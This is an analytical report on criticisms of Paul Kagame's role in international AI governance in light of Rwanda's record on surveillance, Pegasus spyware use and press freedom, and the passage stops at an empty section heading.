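# Criticisms of Paul Kagame's AI governance leadership in light of Rwanda's digital rights record

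## Kagame's role in AI governance and the case for and against it

Paul Kagame has been president of Rwanda since 2000. He commanded the forces of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), now the ruling party, when they halted the genocide against the Tutsi in 1994. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Rwanda* (2025) reports that he won a fourth term in July 2024 with 99 percent of the vote, after a crackdown on the media and civil society.

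Since April 2025, Kagame has taken a leading part in international discussions of how to govern artificial intelligence. Rights groups criticise his government's record on digital rights, chiefly privacy, free expression and access to information online. They report that the state spies on critics and imprisons people for what they say online, and researchers have found AI-generated propaganda supporting him. The government denies or disputes much of this. The controversy is over whether, and how much, this record should count against his role in AI governance.

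### The posts he holds

Kagame hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. More than 1,000 policymakers, business leaders and others attended, including cabinet officials from about 20 African countries, according to *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* (Onukwue, 2025). Strive Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire, co-chaired it. UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* reports that much of the discussion concerned the continent's young population and the skills it would need, and lists upholding human rights among the remaining challenges. The summit produced an Africa Declaration on AI and a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

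He also chairs the board of Smart Africa, an alliance of African states for digital development. *Kagame Sets Out Three Priorities to Make AI Work for Everyone* (Mwasa, 2026) reports that the alliance set up the Africa AI Council in 2025 to help shape the continent's approach to AI. Smart Africa and Rwanda's own AI administration share some people. When Kagame named three senior officials of a new National AI Agency in October 2026, the chief operations officer had earlier spent five years at Smart Africa, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

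Kagame's newest post is co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026. His co-chair is Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the vice-chair is Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the ITU. The launch release, which appears in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*, lists 44 founding members. Of these, 27 are company executives or investors, from firms including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Most of the rest are politicians and heads of international bodies, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland. No human rights organisation has a seat, and neither does the UN's human rights office, though the members include the head of UNESCO, whose brief covers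 freedom of expression.

The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* describes the commission's purpose as finding "practical pathways" to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. Its topics include access to computing infrastructure, data in many languages, the concentration of computing power, and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement and learning. It presents transparency and accountability as things for policymakers to balance against rapid innovation. The document does not mention human rights, surveillance or free expression.

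The commission has no power to make rules. Benioff called it "not a regulatory body" and said "This is a conversation", according to KT Press' account of the launch, *'I Thought I Needed a Break'*. Kagame wants more from it. In remarks on his website, PaulKagame.rw, he said "The objective isn't just to have a conversation" and asked for "tangible and practical outcomes". His model is the Broadband Commission, a similar ITU and UNESCO body that he has co-chaired since 2010. He says it "actually delivered results" by widening internet access, which is a generous inference. Connectivity rose on every continent over those years, but it would have risen to some extent without a commission, and Kagame gave no estimate of how much the commission added.

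### What he asks for, and what he leaves out

In his speech at the Kigali summit, published in full on PaulKagame.rw, Kagame named three priorities for investment. The first two were digital infrastructure, because AI needs fast internet and reliable power, and a trained workforce of African data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts. The third was faster integration of the continent, partly so that states could harmonise their AI governance frameworks. He argued for harmonising them on commercial grounds, since entrepreneurs struggle to scale up their products when every country has different regulations. He also complained that geopolitical competition was overshadowing the technology, and that most of its development was concentrated in a few countries.

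Kagame devoted one sentence of the speech to privacy and safety, saying that much about them remained uncertain. Near the end he warned against letting AI "get involved or drive our politics", and said that terrible things might come of it. Readers who know about the pro-Kagame propaganda may find that warning remarkable, but it is ambiguous. He was talking about geopolitics and diplomacy, so he may have meant relations between states. He did not mention elections, censorship or the press, and nothing in the speech addresses surveillance.

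At the Transform Africa Summit in Guinea in November 2025, Kagame said success would depend on how quickly Africa deployed AI and which problems it chose to apply AI to. He expected AI to contribute 5 percent to Rwanda's GDP and to benefit sectors including health care, education and agriculture. The remarks published on PaulKagame.rw give no date for that figure and do not mention rights.

In Geneva in July 2026, Kagame again listed infrastructure and skills, but his third item was now governance. Mwasa reports that he asked for systems that promote accountability and public trust. This is the closest he has come to the critics' subject, though press accounts of the speech do not specify who he thought should be accountable, or to whom. His other remarks repeated earlier themes. Mwasa quotes him as saying that Africans are "no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology", and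 allAfrica as saying that for AI to serve humanity "we must get it right in Africa and everywhere else". At the commission's launch he urged governments and companies to cooperate and to stop treating AI as another arena for rivalry.

In his Kigali speech of April 2025, Kagame admitted to doubts about AI, citing privacy and safety as examples, but said he was sure of one thing, that technology should be "a force for good". The commission's launch release uses the "force for good" line almost word for word as the co-chair's statement but omits the doubts, so the statement introducing Kagame does not mention privacy. A press officer probably cut the doubts for length, and it would be unreasonable to infer a policy from the omission.

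These silences, on three occasions over fifteen months, suggest that Kagame regards AI governance mainly as a matter of access and development, and that he has not used these platforms to say what limits a government should accept on its own use of the technology. Any single speech would be weak evidence, since heads of state at technology conferences mostly talk about investment.

### Reactions to the July 2026 appointment

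Most of the coverage was favourable or neutral. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) presented the appointments as stronger representation for the continent, and ITWeb Africa's *Kagame co-chairs global AI commission* stressed the greater role for developing economies. According to allAfrica, Benioff praised Kagame's work on the Broadband Commission and said his experience held lessons for the new body.

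Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, the report that broke the story, doubted that such a mixed group could reach concrete goals while countries' AI rules diverge, and thought it might have the most success bringing AI to people without internet access. It said many countries agree that democratic values should govern AI, but did not connect this with Rwanda or mention the country's rights record.

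Explicit statements that Kagame's record on digital rights disqualifies him from leading on AI, or even weakens his standing, are very hard to find. The two subjects have separate literatures. In the summit coverage, the closest is half a sentence in Onukwue's article, which says that Rwanda was becoming Africa's "main town square" for AI despite diplomatic concerns about its part in regional tensions, especially in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Those concerns are about a war and have little to do with privacy or speech.

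Two critical articles from March 2026 show this separation. Both concern a three-year agreement in which Anthropic, the American AI company, committed to bring its systems into Rwanda's health, education and public sectors, and both treat the supplier as the potential abuser. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, objected that no outside body had reviewed the deal. He asked what would happen if the next such partnership were in law enforcement or surveillance, and noted that governments elsewhere on the continent had used such systems against the political opposition. Yet he also wrote "This is not a criticism of Rwanda", and did not mention the reports of the same practice in Rwanda. Harris (2026), in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?*, gathered concerns about lock-in to one vendor and a foreign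 firm's misuse of Rwandan data. The article presents Kagame as a "no-nonsense leader" who may still be unable to stand up to the company.

African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that counts Rwanda among at least 11 African governments that have together spent over $2 billion on AI-enabled city surveillance. It does not mention Kagame or his AI posts. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* makes a similar case from the same study without naming Rwanda.

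### The argument against his leadership

The credibility argument, then, is a reconstruction. Its premises come from people who were mostly writing about other things, and it goes like this:

1. Those who shape the rules for AI should be credible on the harms that the rules address.
2. Surveillance of critics and the manipulation of public speech are among those harms.
3. The Rwandan government's record on both is poor.
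4. So Kagame's leadership on AI governance lacks credibility, or lends his government a respectability it has not earned.

The second premise is the easiest to grant. Kagame himself raised privacy, and gave some sort of warning about AI in politics.

There is a good deal of testimony for the third premise. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, writes that mass surveillance is "institutionalised within Rwanda". It cites a law requiring telecoms providers to keep their systems ready for interception, and reports that the government uses the phone spyware Pegasus, which the government denies. CIPESA's *Universal Periodic Review* carries nearly the same text, so the two should count as one source. Their joint material also calls for an end to uses of AI and spyware that cannot comply with human rights law. This makes it more relevant to the AI debate than most rights reports,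 but it criticises the state's use of the technology rather than what Kagame says at summits. On speech, Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Rwanda 2025* found civic space "severely restricted", and *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024) described a network of accounts that used ChatGPT to promote his candidacy. The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, argues that power in Rwanda is concentrated around Kagame and that neither parliament nor the courts check it. If that is right, it is difficult to separate the state's conduct from Kagame's, which is a reason to hold him personally answerable for it.

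The argument's first premise is a poor fit for a commission that makes no rules. It fits the Smart Africa post better, because there Kagame is promoting common frameworks that African governments would apply to themselves, and a chairman with a poor record on surveillance has an obvious interest in keeping limits on surveillance out of them. There is no evidence that he has done so, but the interest alone is a reason for scrutiny, as it would be for a bank director asked to chair a review of banking rules.

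The conclusion also contains two complaints that need different evidence. The first is that Kagame lacks credibility, which is about whether to trust his judgement and motives. The second is that the posts make his government look more respectable, which reduces the pressure on it over abuses. This second complaint carries more weight if the commission is weak, because a body that only holds conversations can give its co-chairs little except standing.

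Some evidence supports the link between image and pressure. The Human Rights Foundation told a UN review that Rwanda had enjoyed a relatively positive reputation despite its record, according to a summary by the UN Human Rights Council (2026). When Human Rights Watch published *Join Us or Die* (2023), its study of Rwandan repression abroad, in October 2023, it complained that countries with close ties to Rwanda "rarely — if ever" raise human rights concerns with it in public, Taipei Times (2023) reported. International bodies describe Kagame in flattering terms. The AI for Good Global Commission's biography, *Co-Chair — H.E. President Paul Kagame*, lists peace, reconciliation and access to information technology as hallmarks of his administration and includes no criticism. The World Economic Forum's *Paul Kagame* credits him with awards for, among other things, the "promotion of human rights".

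The dates weaken the claim that Kagame's AI posts improve his reputation. Human Rights Watch was already describing this indulgence of Rwanda eighteen months before the Kigali summit, and by then Kagame had co-chaired a UN-backed technology commission for thirteen years. His AI posts may be more a result of his good reputation than a cause of it. To show that they add to it, a critic would have to identify a government or company that softened its line on Rwanda because of them, and no such case is on record.

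### The argument for his leadership

The government rejects the third premise. When Human Rights Watch published its 2023 report, the government spokeswoman, Yolande Makolo, accused the organisation of presenting a "distorted picture of Rwanda". The government's supporters can also cite the World Justice Project's 2025 rule of law index, which ranked Rwanda first of 34 African countries and 39th of 143 worldwide, according to The New Times' *Rwanda leads Africa in rule of law, report says*. The ranking is relevant because the index's eight factors include fundamental rights and constraints on government powers. But the overall rank also reflects order, security and the absence of corruption, and a country can score well on those while monitoring journalists' phones.

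Defenders also argue, without disputing Rwanda's digital rights record, that it matters less than critics think. One argument is that a few countries control most of the computing power and talent, and if Africans are absent from discussions of AI, others will decide its direction. *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, made this point in September 2026 with a set of questions for telling whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is merely a market for it. This is a strong argument for African seats on the commission but a weaker one for Kagame as chair, since the other members include ministers from Nigeria, Namibia and Togo, an African Union commissioner and the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization. Kagame differs from them in his long service on the Broadband Commission, his position at Smart Africa and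 his readiness to host.

Rwanda's domestic work on AI also supports the case for Kagame's role. The International Science Council (2026) notes that the country placed third in Africa in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI, partly because it adopted a national policy early, and that in March 2025 the government announced a plan for 50 AI applications in health care, education, agriculture and public administration. Kagame told the Geneva summit that a Health Intelligence Center already analyses real-time data to predict disease outbreaks. Sofi, who worries about accountability, still calls Kigali one of the most deliberate governments in East Africa in adopting technology and expects real benefits for health workers and students. Some of this work is still only planned. It gives Kagame some credibility on using AI in a poor country, the subject of most of his proposals, but has no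 bearing on whether he can be trusted with the data.

A more philosophical reply, again a reconstruction, is that a speaker's record cannot refute what he says. African countries need reliable electricity for AI whether or not Rwanda bought spyware. This is logically correct, and it answers critics who would reject the Kigali agenda because of its host. It does not settle who should hold the chair, because a chair influences what gets discussed and what gets left out, and others have to rely on his good faith. The reply also works better for some proposals than for others. Anyone can check the case for power stations, but a call for "accountability and public trust" is partly a promise about how the speaker's own government will behave, and its record is evidence of whether it will keep that promise.

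Finally, other commissioners are open to similar criticism. Nigeria's communications minister sits on the commission, and the study that African Arguments cites put Nigeria's spending on AI-enabled surveillance at more than 470 million dollars, the largest sum it reported for any single country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also a member, and The Intercept (2026) criticized that company for warning about authoritarian governments while taking money from an investment fund that Abu Dhabi's royal family controls. Critics who object only to Kagame need to explain why they don't hold other commissioners to the same standard. They could answer that he is a co-chair while these two are ordinary members, and that rights groups accuse his government of jailing people as well as surveilling them. They could also apply the standard to everyone, but then their objection would be to how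 the ITU chose its commissioners.

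## Spyware and surveillance

The most serious surveillance allegation against Kagame's government is that it used Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on exiled critics, Ugandan officials and senior figures in its own party. The government says it does not have the software. Pegasus is not an AI system, but the case is the best available evidence of how restrained the Rwandan state is with a powerful surveillance tool.

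### What Pegasus does to a phone

Whoever controls Pegasus on a phone can read or hear almost everything that passes through it, according to a June 2022 memorandum by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware. The memorandum accompanies *Statement of Carine Kanimba* (2022), an alleged victim's testimony to a US congressional committee. A Pegasus operator can copy passwords, photos, files and contacts, track the phone's location, and switch on the microphone and camera to record a room. Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp give no protection, because Pegasus records messages on the phone itself, where they are readable. It can also steal the tokens that keep someone logged in to a cloud account.

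In earlier attacks, the target usually had to tap a malicious link, as Citizen Lab's *Hide and Seek* (2018) explains. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) dates the first "zero-click" attacks it observed, which require no action from the target, to May 2018. One succeeded against a fully updated iPhone 12 in July 2021, so being careful doesn't help much against them.

Accounts of Rwanda and Pegasus often run four claims together:

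- someone selected a phone number as a possible target;
- someone attacked the phone;
- the attack succeeded, and Pegasus ran on the phone;
- the client behind it was the Rwandan state.

The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, reported that Rwanda had used the spyware to tap the phones of senior Ugandan officials. Its evidence was that their numbers appeared on a list, which does not by itself show that the phones were tapped.

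### The leaked list

Amnesty International and the Paris-based media non-profit Forbidden Stories obtained that leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers and, with more than 80 journalists, published their findings in July 2021 as the Pegasus Project. Amnesty International's *Pegasus Project* announcement attributes more than 3,500 of the numbers to Rwanda and accuses it of selecting activists, journalists, political opponents, foreign politicians and diplomats since 2016.

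According to The Observer, the list does not identify who entered the numbers or why, and reporters had identified just over 1,000 people across the entire leak. The reporters could hardly have known that all 3,500 Rwanda-linked numbers belonged to activists, politicians and similar figures. Amnesty's announcement also does not explain how it linked the numbers to Rwanda. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong for the list, even if the tests on individual phones are sound.

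NSO replied that the data had nothing to do with its clients' targets. In a statement quoted in Kagire's *Rwanda Reaffirms It Doesn't Use Pegasus, Says Accusations Part of Smear Campaign*, the company suggested that the numbers came from sources such as HLR lookups, routine queries that anyone can make to the databases in which mobile networks record their subscribers. This is a fair objection to treating the list as a record of victims, but it does not explain why Amnesty's laboratory found signs of an attack or infection on 37 of the 67 or more devices it examined from the leak. On many of those 37, the surveillance attempt began soon after the time stamp beside the number on the list, in some cases within seconds. The two accounts may be compatible, since an operator would have good reason to look up a number before attacking it. The list probably records interest in a phone, which sometimes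 led to an attack.

The Ugandans on the list included the former prime minister Ruhakana Rugunda, the foreign minister Sam Kutesa and General David Muhoozi, a former chief of defence forces. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, adds the intelligence officer Joseph Ocwet. *Pegasus in Rwanda* (Rueckert, Pfenniger and Reynaud, 2024) reported that the list also held the numbers of at least a dozen Rwandan political figures and their relatives. Someone had selected the numbers of Tharcisse Karugarama, a former justice minister, in October 2017; James Musoni, then or until recently the infrastructure minister, in April 2018; and Anne Rwigara, whose sister Diane had tried to run against Kagame, in February 2019. The reporters could not examine these phones or establish why anyone had chosen them. For both the Rwandans and the Ugandans, the public evidence shows only that their numbers were selected.

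### How the forensic tests work

Proof of an attack or an infection has to come from the phone. An iPhone logs which processes (running programs) have used the network, and when. Amnesty's researchers found a process called "bh" on the phones of two Moroccans that had started right after the browser visited a known Pegasus address. The same name appears in a copy of Pegasus that Citizen Lab obtained in 2016, when someone used it against an activist in the United Arab Emirates. Amnesty used such cases to compile a list of process names that indicate Pegasus.

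A harmless app could happen to use one of those names, producing a false positive. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* reports that Citizen Lab's own list, compiled by a similar method, included 28 of Amnesty's 45 names. Citizen Lab had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app.

### Carine Kanimba's phone

Carine Kanimba, a dual Belgian and US citizen, is the adopted daughter of Paul Rusesabagina, the hotel manager who inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda* by sheltering more than 1,200 people during the genocide. He later became a prominent critic of Kagame. In August 2020 he boarded a private jet in Dubai that took him to Kigali, and Rwanda's justice minister later acknowledged that the government had worked with one of Rusesabagina's associates to lure him there. In September 2021 a Rwandan court convicted him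 of belonging to a terrorist group and sentenced him to 25 years. Kanimba was campaigning for his release when Forbidden Stories contacted her in February 2021 and offered to have her phone tested.

Amnesty's log of the phone, which Kanimba submitted with her testimony, has well over a hundred entries. The processes with Pegasus names date from 28 January to 3 July 2021. One earlier entry, from 24 November 2020, is for a deleted process record with about 169 megabytes of outgoing data. It may be left over from an earlier infection, but it has no process name, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

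The log also records attempted zero-click attacks through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, on four days in May 2021. These probably failed to infect the phone, because no Pegasus process appears between 28 April and 14 June. On 14 June, attack-related notifications arrived at 00:06, a process crashed at 00:09, and a Pegasus process was running by 00:13. Much the same sequence recurs on 18, 23 and 29 June and on 3 July, as someone repeatedly tried to regain access to the phone.

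Belgium's military intelligence service, the SGRS, also examined the phone. In a letter to Kanimba dated 8 December 2021, it reported three indicators of Pegasus between January and July of that year, in agreement with Amnesty. Because the SGRS used Amnesty's own list of indicators, its finding confirms that the traces were on the phone, but the case for attributing them to Pegasus depends on Amnesty's work and Citizen Lab's review of it. The SGRS mentioned circumstantial evidence about the attacker's identity but wrote that it "could not attribute with certainty the initiator of the attack".

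The infection is about as well established as a spyware infection can be. We don't know what the operator took from the phone, because the log shows when the spyware ran but not what anyone heard or copied. Kanimba told the committee that the spyware started up as she and her mother walked into a meeting with Belgium's foreign minister, and that it was active during calls with the US hostage envoy's team. If so, the operator could have listened. Her statement that Rwanda used the surveillance to stay ahead of the family's campaign is an inference, though a natural one.

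### Was Rwanda the client?

Traces of Pegasus on a phone do not identify the customer, and a victim's presence in Belgium does not show that it was Rwanda. Comité R's *Enquête de contrôle à la suite des révélations sur l'utilisation du logiciel* (2022), an inquiry by the body that oversees Belgium's intelligence services, also describes a Belgian activist from Western Sahara on whose phone Amnesty found traces from the same months of 2021. Few people would suspect Rwanda of that attack. The case against Rwanda depends on who the other victims were, when they were attacked, and what insiders have said about a contract.

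Citizen Lab's June 2022 memorandum concerns Kanimba's cousin, Jean Paul Nsonzerumpa, who lived in the same house. It reports infections on or around ten dates between 4 October and 17 November 2020, starting about five weeks after Rusesabagina's abduction. The memorandum does not name a client either, but it is hard to think of a government other than Rwanda's that would want to monitor both cousins that autumn.

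The SGRS went further in the case of Peter Verlinden, a Belgian journalist who specialises in Central Africa, and his wife, Marie Bamutese, a former Rwandan refugee. According to The Wire, an Indian news site that took part in the Pegasus Project, the service judged in September 2021 that Pegasus had probably targeted both phones and that the intrusion was "very likely initiated by Rwanda". The service cited the couple's background and the timing of the intrusion, between late September and early November 2020, when Rusesabagina's abduction was drawing criticism in the Western press. NSO dismissed the findings as "probable estimates" from an anonymous actor. They were probabilistic, but they came from the intelligence service of a country with no evident reason to antagonise Rwanda, and such services seldom name a culprit.

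Older technical evidence also suggests that Rwanda used Pegasus, but it is inconclusive. For its 2018 study, Citizen Lab scanned the internet for servers that behaved like Pegasus servers and grouped them into 36 systems, each apparently run by a different operator. It then checked whether customers of internet providers around the world had recently looked up those servers' addresses, as an infected phone would. One operator, active from June 2017, seemed to focus on Africa's Great Lakes region. It used a politically themed web address and had suspected infections in Rwanda, Uganda, Kenya and South Africa. Citizen Lab labelled this operator GRANDLACS and did not identify the government behind it. The evidence is consistent with Rwanda but might also fit a neighbouring country, and the researchers warned that private networks and satellite links can make the locations inaccurate.

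The most direct evidence concerns the sale of Pegasus to Rwanda. According to Rueckert and colleagues, several Israeli intelligence sources told the newspaper Haaretz that Rwanda had signed a contract for the spyware by 2017, with a Rwandan police officer taking part, and that the contract ended in 2021. The sources are anonymous and no one has published the contract. However, NSO told the same reporters that it "has had no active clients in Rwanda since 2021". The company says it cannot confirm or deny particular customers, and its statement does not strictly assert that it had a client there before 2021, but a company that had never sold to Rwanda would have no reason to mention a date.

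This evidence makes Rwanda by far the most likely client in the Kanimba case. The same reasoning applies to her cousin and, a little less firmly, to Verlinden and Bamutese. It does not show that all 3,500 phone numbers belonged to victims.

### The government's denials

Vincent Biruta, then foreign minister and government spokesman, responded to the Pegasus Project in July 2021 by saying that Rwanda does not use the system and "does not possess this technical capability in any form". He called the accusations part of a campaign to cause tension between Rwanda and other countries. His categorical denial, if true, would rule out the attribution to Rwanda, but he offered no other explanation of who had hacked the phones of Rusesabagina's family. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, which would mean that another state was responsible if Rwanda was not.

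Biruta also relied on a denial that Kagame had given in November 2019. Kagame said then that Rwanda, like any other country, gathers intelligence on its enemies, and that it monitors communications but relies mainly on human sources. Of Pegasus he said "I wish I could have access to this technology!", but added that it was too expensive to spend on people who did not matter. The Observer printed these remarks in 2021 as if they were a reply to the Pegasus Project, but both Kagire and ARTICLE 19 date them to 2019. The known infections in the Rusesabagina and Verlinden cases began about ten months after Kagame spoke, so his remarks cannot rebut that evidence. His argument about cost is also weak, because Rwanda considered Rusesabagina important enough to justify a chartered jet. Pegasus reportedly costs a client millions of dollars, which is a lot of money for Rwanda but affordable for a state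 that considers the targets important.

Another episode from the same trial makes unsupported official denials of surveillance less credible, though it proves nothing about Pegasus. A June 2021 report by the barrister Geoffrey Robertson and the American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights, also among Kanimba's papers, describes an Al Jazeera interview with the justice minister, Johnston Busingye. Busingye said the authorities had not intercepted Rusesabagina's communications with his lawyers. His public relations team then accidentally sent Al Jazeera a video of him preparing for the interview. In it, he indicated that prison staff had gone through the legal papers and found what he called escape plans.

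Rwanda has had at least one outside defender, Jonathan Scott. *Ms. Kanimba Goes to Washington*, in *Chasing Shadows*, cites his *Exonerating Rwanda*. Anyone who wants to clear Rwanda on technical grounds has to explain away the results of two laboratories. Questioning the attribution is more promising, but defenders would still have to address NSO's statement.

### What has emerged since 2021

Later records add little about Rwanda. WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO over a 2019 attack on its users was the most likely source of proof of Rwanda's involvement. WhatsApp had warned at least six dissidents with links to Rwanda that they were among the targets, and its court filings mentioned the hacking of Rwandan dissidents, according to Kirchgaessner (2020), in *WhatsApp says Israeli firm NSO Group 'deeply involved' in hacking its users*. But at a hearing in 2025, NSO's lawyer named only Mexico,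 Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as customers. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *NSO Group lawyer names spyware customers in 2019 WhatsApp hack lawsuit*, reports that the lawyer said the evidence identified at least eight customers, and that the judge called the record "opaque" on which of them had carried out the attacks. It is unclear whether Rwanda is among the customers he did not name. Documents from the case also list 1,223 targets by country, including four in Belgium, but Calcalist's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* points out that a target's location does not identify the client. Syria, for example, is on the list even though NSO is not allowed to sell there.

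In June 2023, after a year-long inquiry into spyware, the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 411 votes to 97. According to *Spyware*, the Parliament's press release on the vote, members saw "strong indications" that Morocco and Rwanda had spied on high-profile EU citizens. This was a political judgement based on evidence that was mostly public already.

No forensic finding from 2025 or 2026 appears to name Rwanda. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that the first Pegasus infection Citizen Lab confirmed in 2026 was in Serbia. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said in 2024 that his group saw no sign that Rwanda was a current customer. The documented infections therefore ended almost four years before the Kigali summit, and describing Rwanda's use of Pegasus in the present tense goes beyond the evidence. Rueckert and colleagues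 describe Rwanda's access as "revoked", which suggests that Rwanda did not choose to stop.

### Surveillance of Rwandans abroad

If Kagame was right that Rwanda relies mainly on human sources, the loss of Pegasus may not have changed much for exiles. In its 2023 study of repression abroad, Human Rights Watch describes surveillance as one of several tactics used together, along with killings, disappearances, misuse of police and courts, online harassment and pressure on relatives in Rwanda. It interviewed more than 150 people, in countries from Mozambique to Australia. One case in the study is that of Joseph Mazimpaka, who had refused to fight for the M23, a Rwandan-backed armed group in Congo, and left Uganda because someone was following him. In 2017, men led by a Rwandan intelligence agent tried to kidnap him in Tanzania, but police stopped their car and found him bound and blindfolded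 in the back.

*Clandestine activities and suspicious deaths strain Belgium-Rwanda relations* (Pfenniger, 2024) cites government sources in Belgium who say the Rwandan embassy supervises a network of agents who monitor the diaspora and sometimes use violence against it. These officials are anonymous, but their account fits Human Rights Watch's interviews and, to some extent, Kagame's own boast that Rwanda is very good at human intelligence. Spyware is more dangerous to exiles when agents nearby can act on the information it collects.

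### What Rwandan law allows

Kagame said in 2019 that rules govern intelligence work. Rwanda's constitution protects privacy, and the country ratified the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data that year, but its rules on interception are much looser. Under the interception law, as passed in 2013, security agencies need a warrant from a prosecutor designated by the justice minister, not from a judge. In urgent cases the prosecutor can give the warrant orally and put it in writing afterwards. Inspectors appointed by the president check that interceptions comply with the law, so the executive is involved in both authorising and reviewing them. A Rwandan warrant could not have made it lawful to hack a phone in Belgium.

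In October 2021, three months after the Pegasus Project, Rwanda enacted a law on personal data and privacy, which the National Cyber Security Authority enforces by supervising compliance. CIPESA's *Joint Stakeholder Submission to the Fourth Cycle of the Universal Periodic Review* (2025), written with the Pan African Lawyers Union, calls the law a positive step but reports wide criticism that it is weak on judicial oversight, redress and openness about government surveillance. The two groups want independent oversight of surveillance and a data regulator free from executive interference. Their criticism is central to the dispute over Kagame's credibility, because a data protection law can bind hospitals and banks strictly while doing little to restrain the security services.

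CIPESA also says that the authorities have installed closed-circuit cameras across the country, and links them to the surveillance of journalists. It does not mention face recognition. The March 2026 study counted Rwanda among the African buyers of AI-enabled city surveillance, which suggests that some of the equipment can do more than record, but spending figures do not show how the police use it.

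The newest measure affects nearly everyone with a phone. In August 2024, eight months before Kagame opened the Kigali summit, the telecoms regulator issued rules that require users to pass a biometric check when they register a SIM card and mobile companies to keep the registration data for ten years. Freedom House, an American democracy watchdog, lowered Rwanda's score for anonymous communication because of the rules. Many countries register SIM cards, usually to deter fraud, and the ten-year requirement covers registration details, not the content of calls. Still, the rules make it much harder to get an anonymous number, which matters to a source who wants to call a journalist. Unlike the Pegasus allegations, which rely on leaks or inference, these rules were published by the regulator itself.

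## Online speech, the press and AI-made propaganda

Rwanda's score fell from 36 to 34 out of 100 in the 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's report on internet freedom. It lost one point because of the SIM rule and the other because courts had imposed long prison sentences for online activity. A score of 100 is the most free, and anything below 40 counts as "not free".

### How Freedom House reaches the score

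For each country, Freedom House answers 21 questions worth between three and six points each, and adds up the points. The questions come in three groups:

| Group | Example of a question | Rwanda | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | Can people afford the internet? | 13 | 25 |
| Limits on content | Do users censor themselves? | 11 | 35 |
| Violations of user rights | Does anyone punish people for online activity? | 10 | 40 |

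Rwanda does best on network infrastructure, scoring 5 of 6 on whether the government uses its control of that infrastructure to restrict connections. It scores 0 of 4 for self-censorship, the only zero among the 21 answers, and 1 of 6 for state surveillance of internet activity. Freedom House published a newer edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, in October 2026. Unless that edition rescored Rwanda, the country's latest score is still 34, which covers the year to May 2025.

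The index's access questions raise Rwanda's overall score, even though poverty makes internet service hard to afford and the country gets only 1 of 3 points for affordability. Access accounts for a quarter of the available points. Rwanda earns 52 percent of those points and 28 percent of the rest, so it would score lower on an index of speech and privacy alone.

The overlap between questions is a more serious weakness. One long prison sentence for a YouTuber can lower the scores for criminal law, punishment and self-censorship, so the total partly counts the same facts several times. Freedom House also abridged the 2025 country report for lack of money, so readers have to consult the previous edition for the full reasoning behind the zero for self-censorship. The two-point fall reflects one set of prison sentences and one regulation, and is weak evidence about whether ordinary Rwandans became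 less free that year. The scores for individual questions are more informative than the total.

Rwanda's justice minister, Emmanuel Ugirashebuja, gave the UN different figures in January 2026. His opening statement, which the Government of Rwanda (2026) published, cites the World Justice Project's favourable ranking, another index that put Rwanda 29th in the world for judicial independence, and a score of 76.7 percent on the Rwanda Media Barometer, a domestic assessment. He also counted 39 radio stations, 24 television stations and 169 licensed online outlets. These counts show that Rwanda has a media industry but don't measure what it can publish. The barometer is more relevant, but if Freedom House is right about self-censorship, Rwandans may be as careful when answering a pollster as they are online.

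### What press freedom groups report

Freedom House's broader survey, *Freedom in the World*, gave Rwanda 21 out of 100 in 2026, the same as the year before. Rwanda scored 0 out of 4 both for free and independent media and for people's freedom to express views on sensitive topics without fear of surveillance or retribution.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group based in Paris, ranked Rwanda 139th of 180 countries in 2026, up from 146th in 2025, according to State Media Monitor. Declines elsewhere may partly explain the rise, because the group found press freedom worldwide at its lowest level in 25 years. Rwanda was probably just outside the worst category, although Modern Ghana's *Press freedom at lowest level in 25 years, warns Reporters Without Borders* includes it there. The article counts forty countries in that category, and the bottom forty places begin at 141st.

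The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) counted five journalists in Rwandan prisons in December 2025, four of them YouTube commentators. That tied Rwanda with Ethiopia and Niger as Africa's fourth-worst jailer of journalists, according to Reuters Institute's *Inside Rwanda's campaign to silence independent journalism*. Progressive International's *Hybrid Repression* (2026) gives a higher figure of 13, but that number comes from a search of CPJ's database covering 1992 to 2025. CPJ also asked Rwanda to investigate allegations that prison officials had tortured journalists, according to Radio Free's *CPJ urges Rwanda to improve press freedom ahead of UN rights review* (2026). Amnesty International says members of the political opposition faced unfair prosecution in 2025.

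### Prison for YouTube videos

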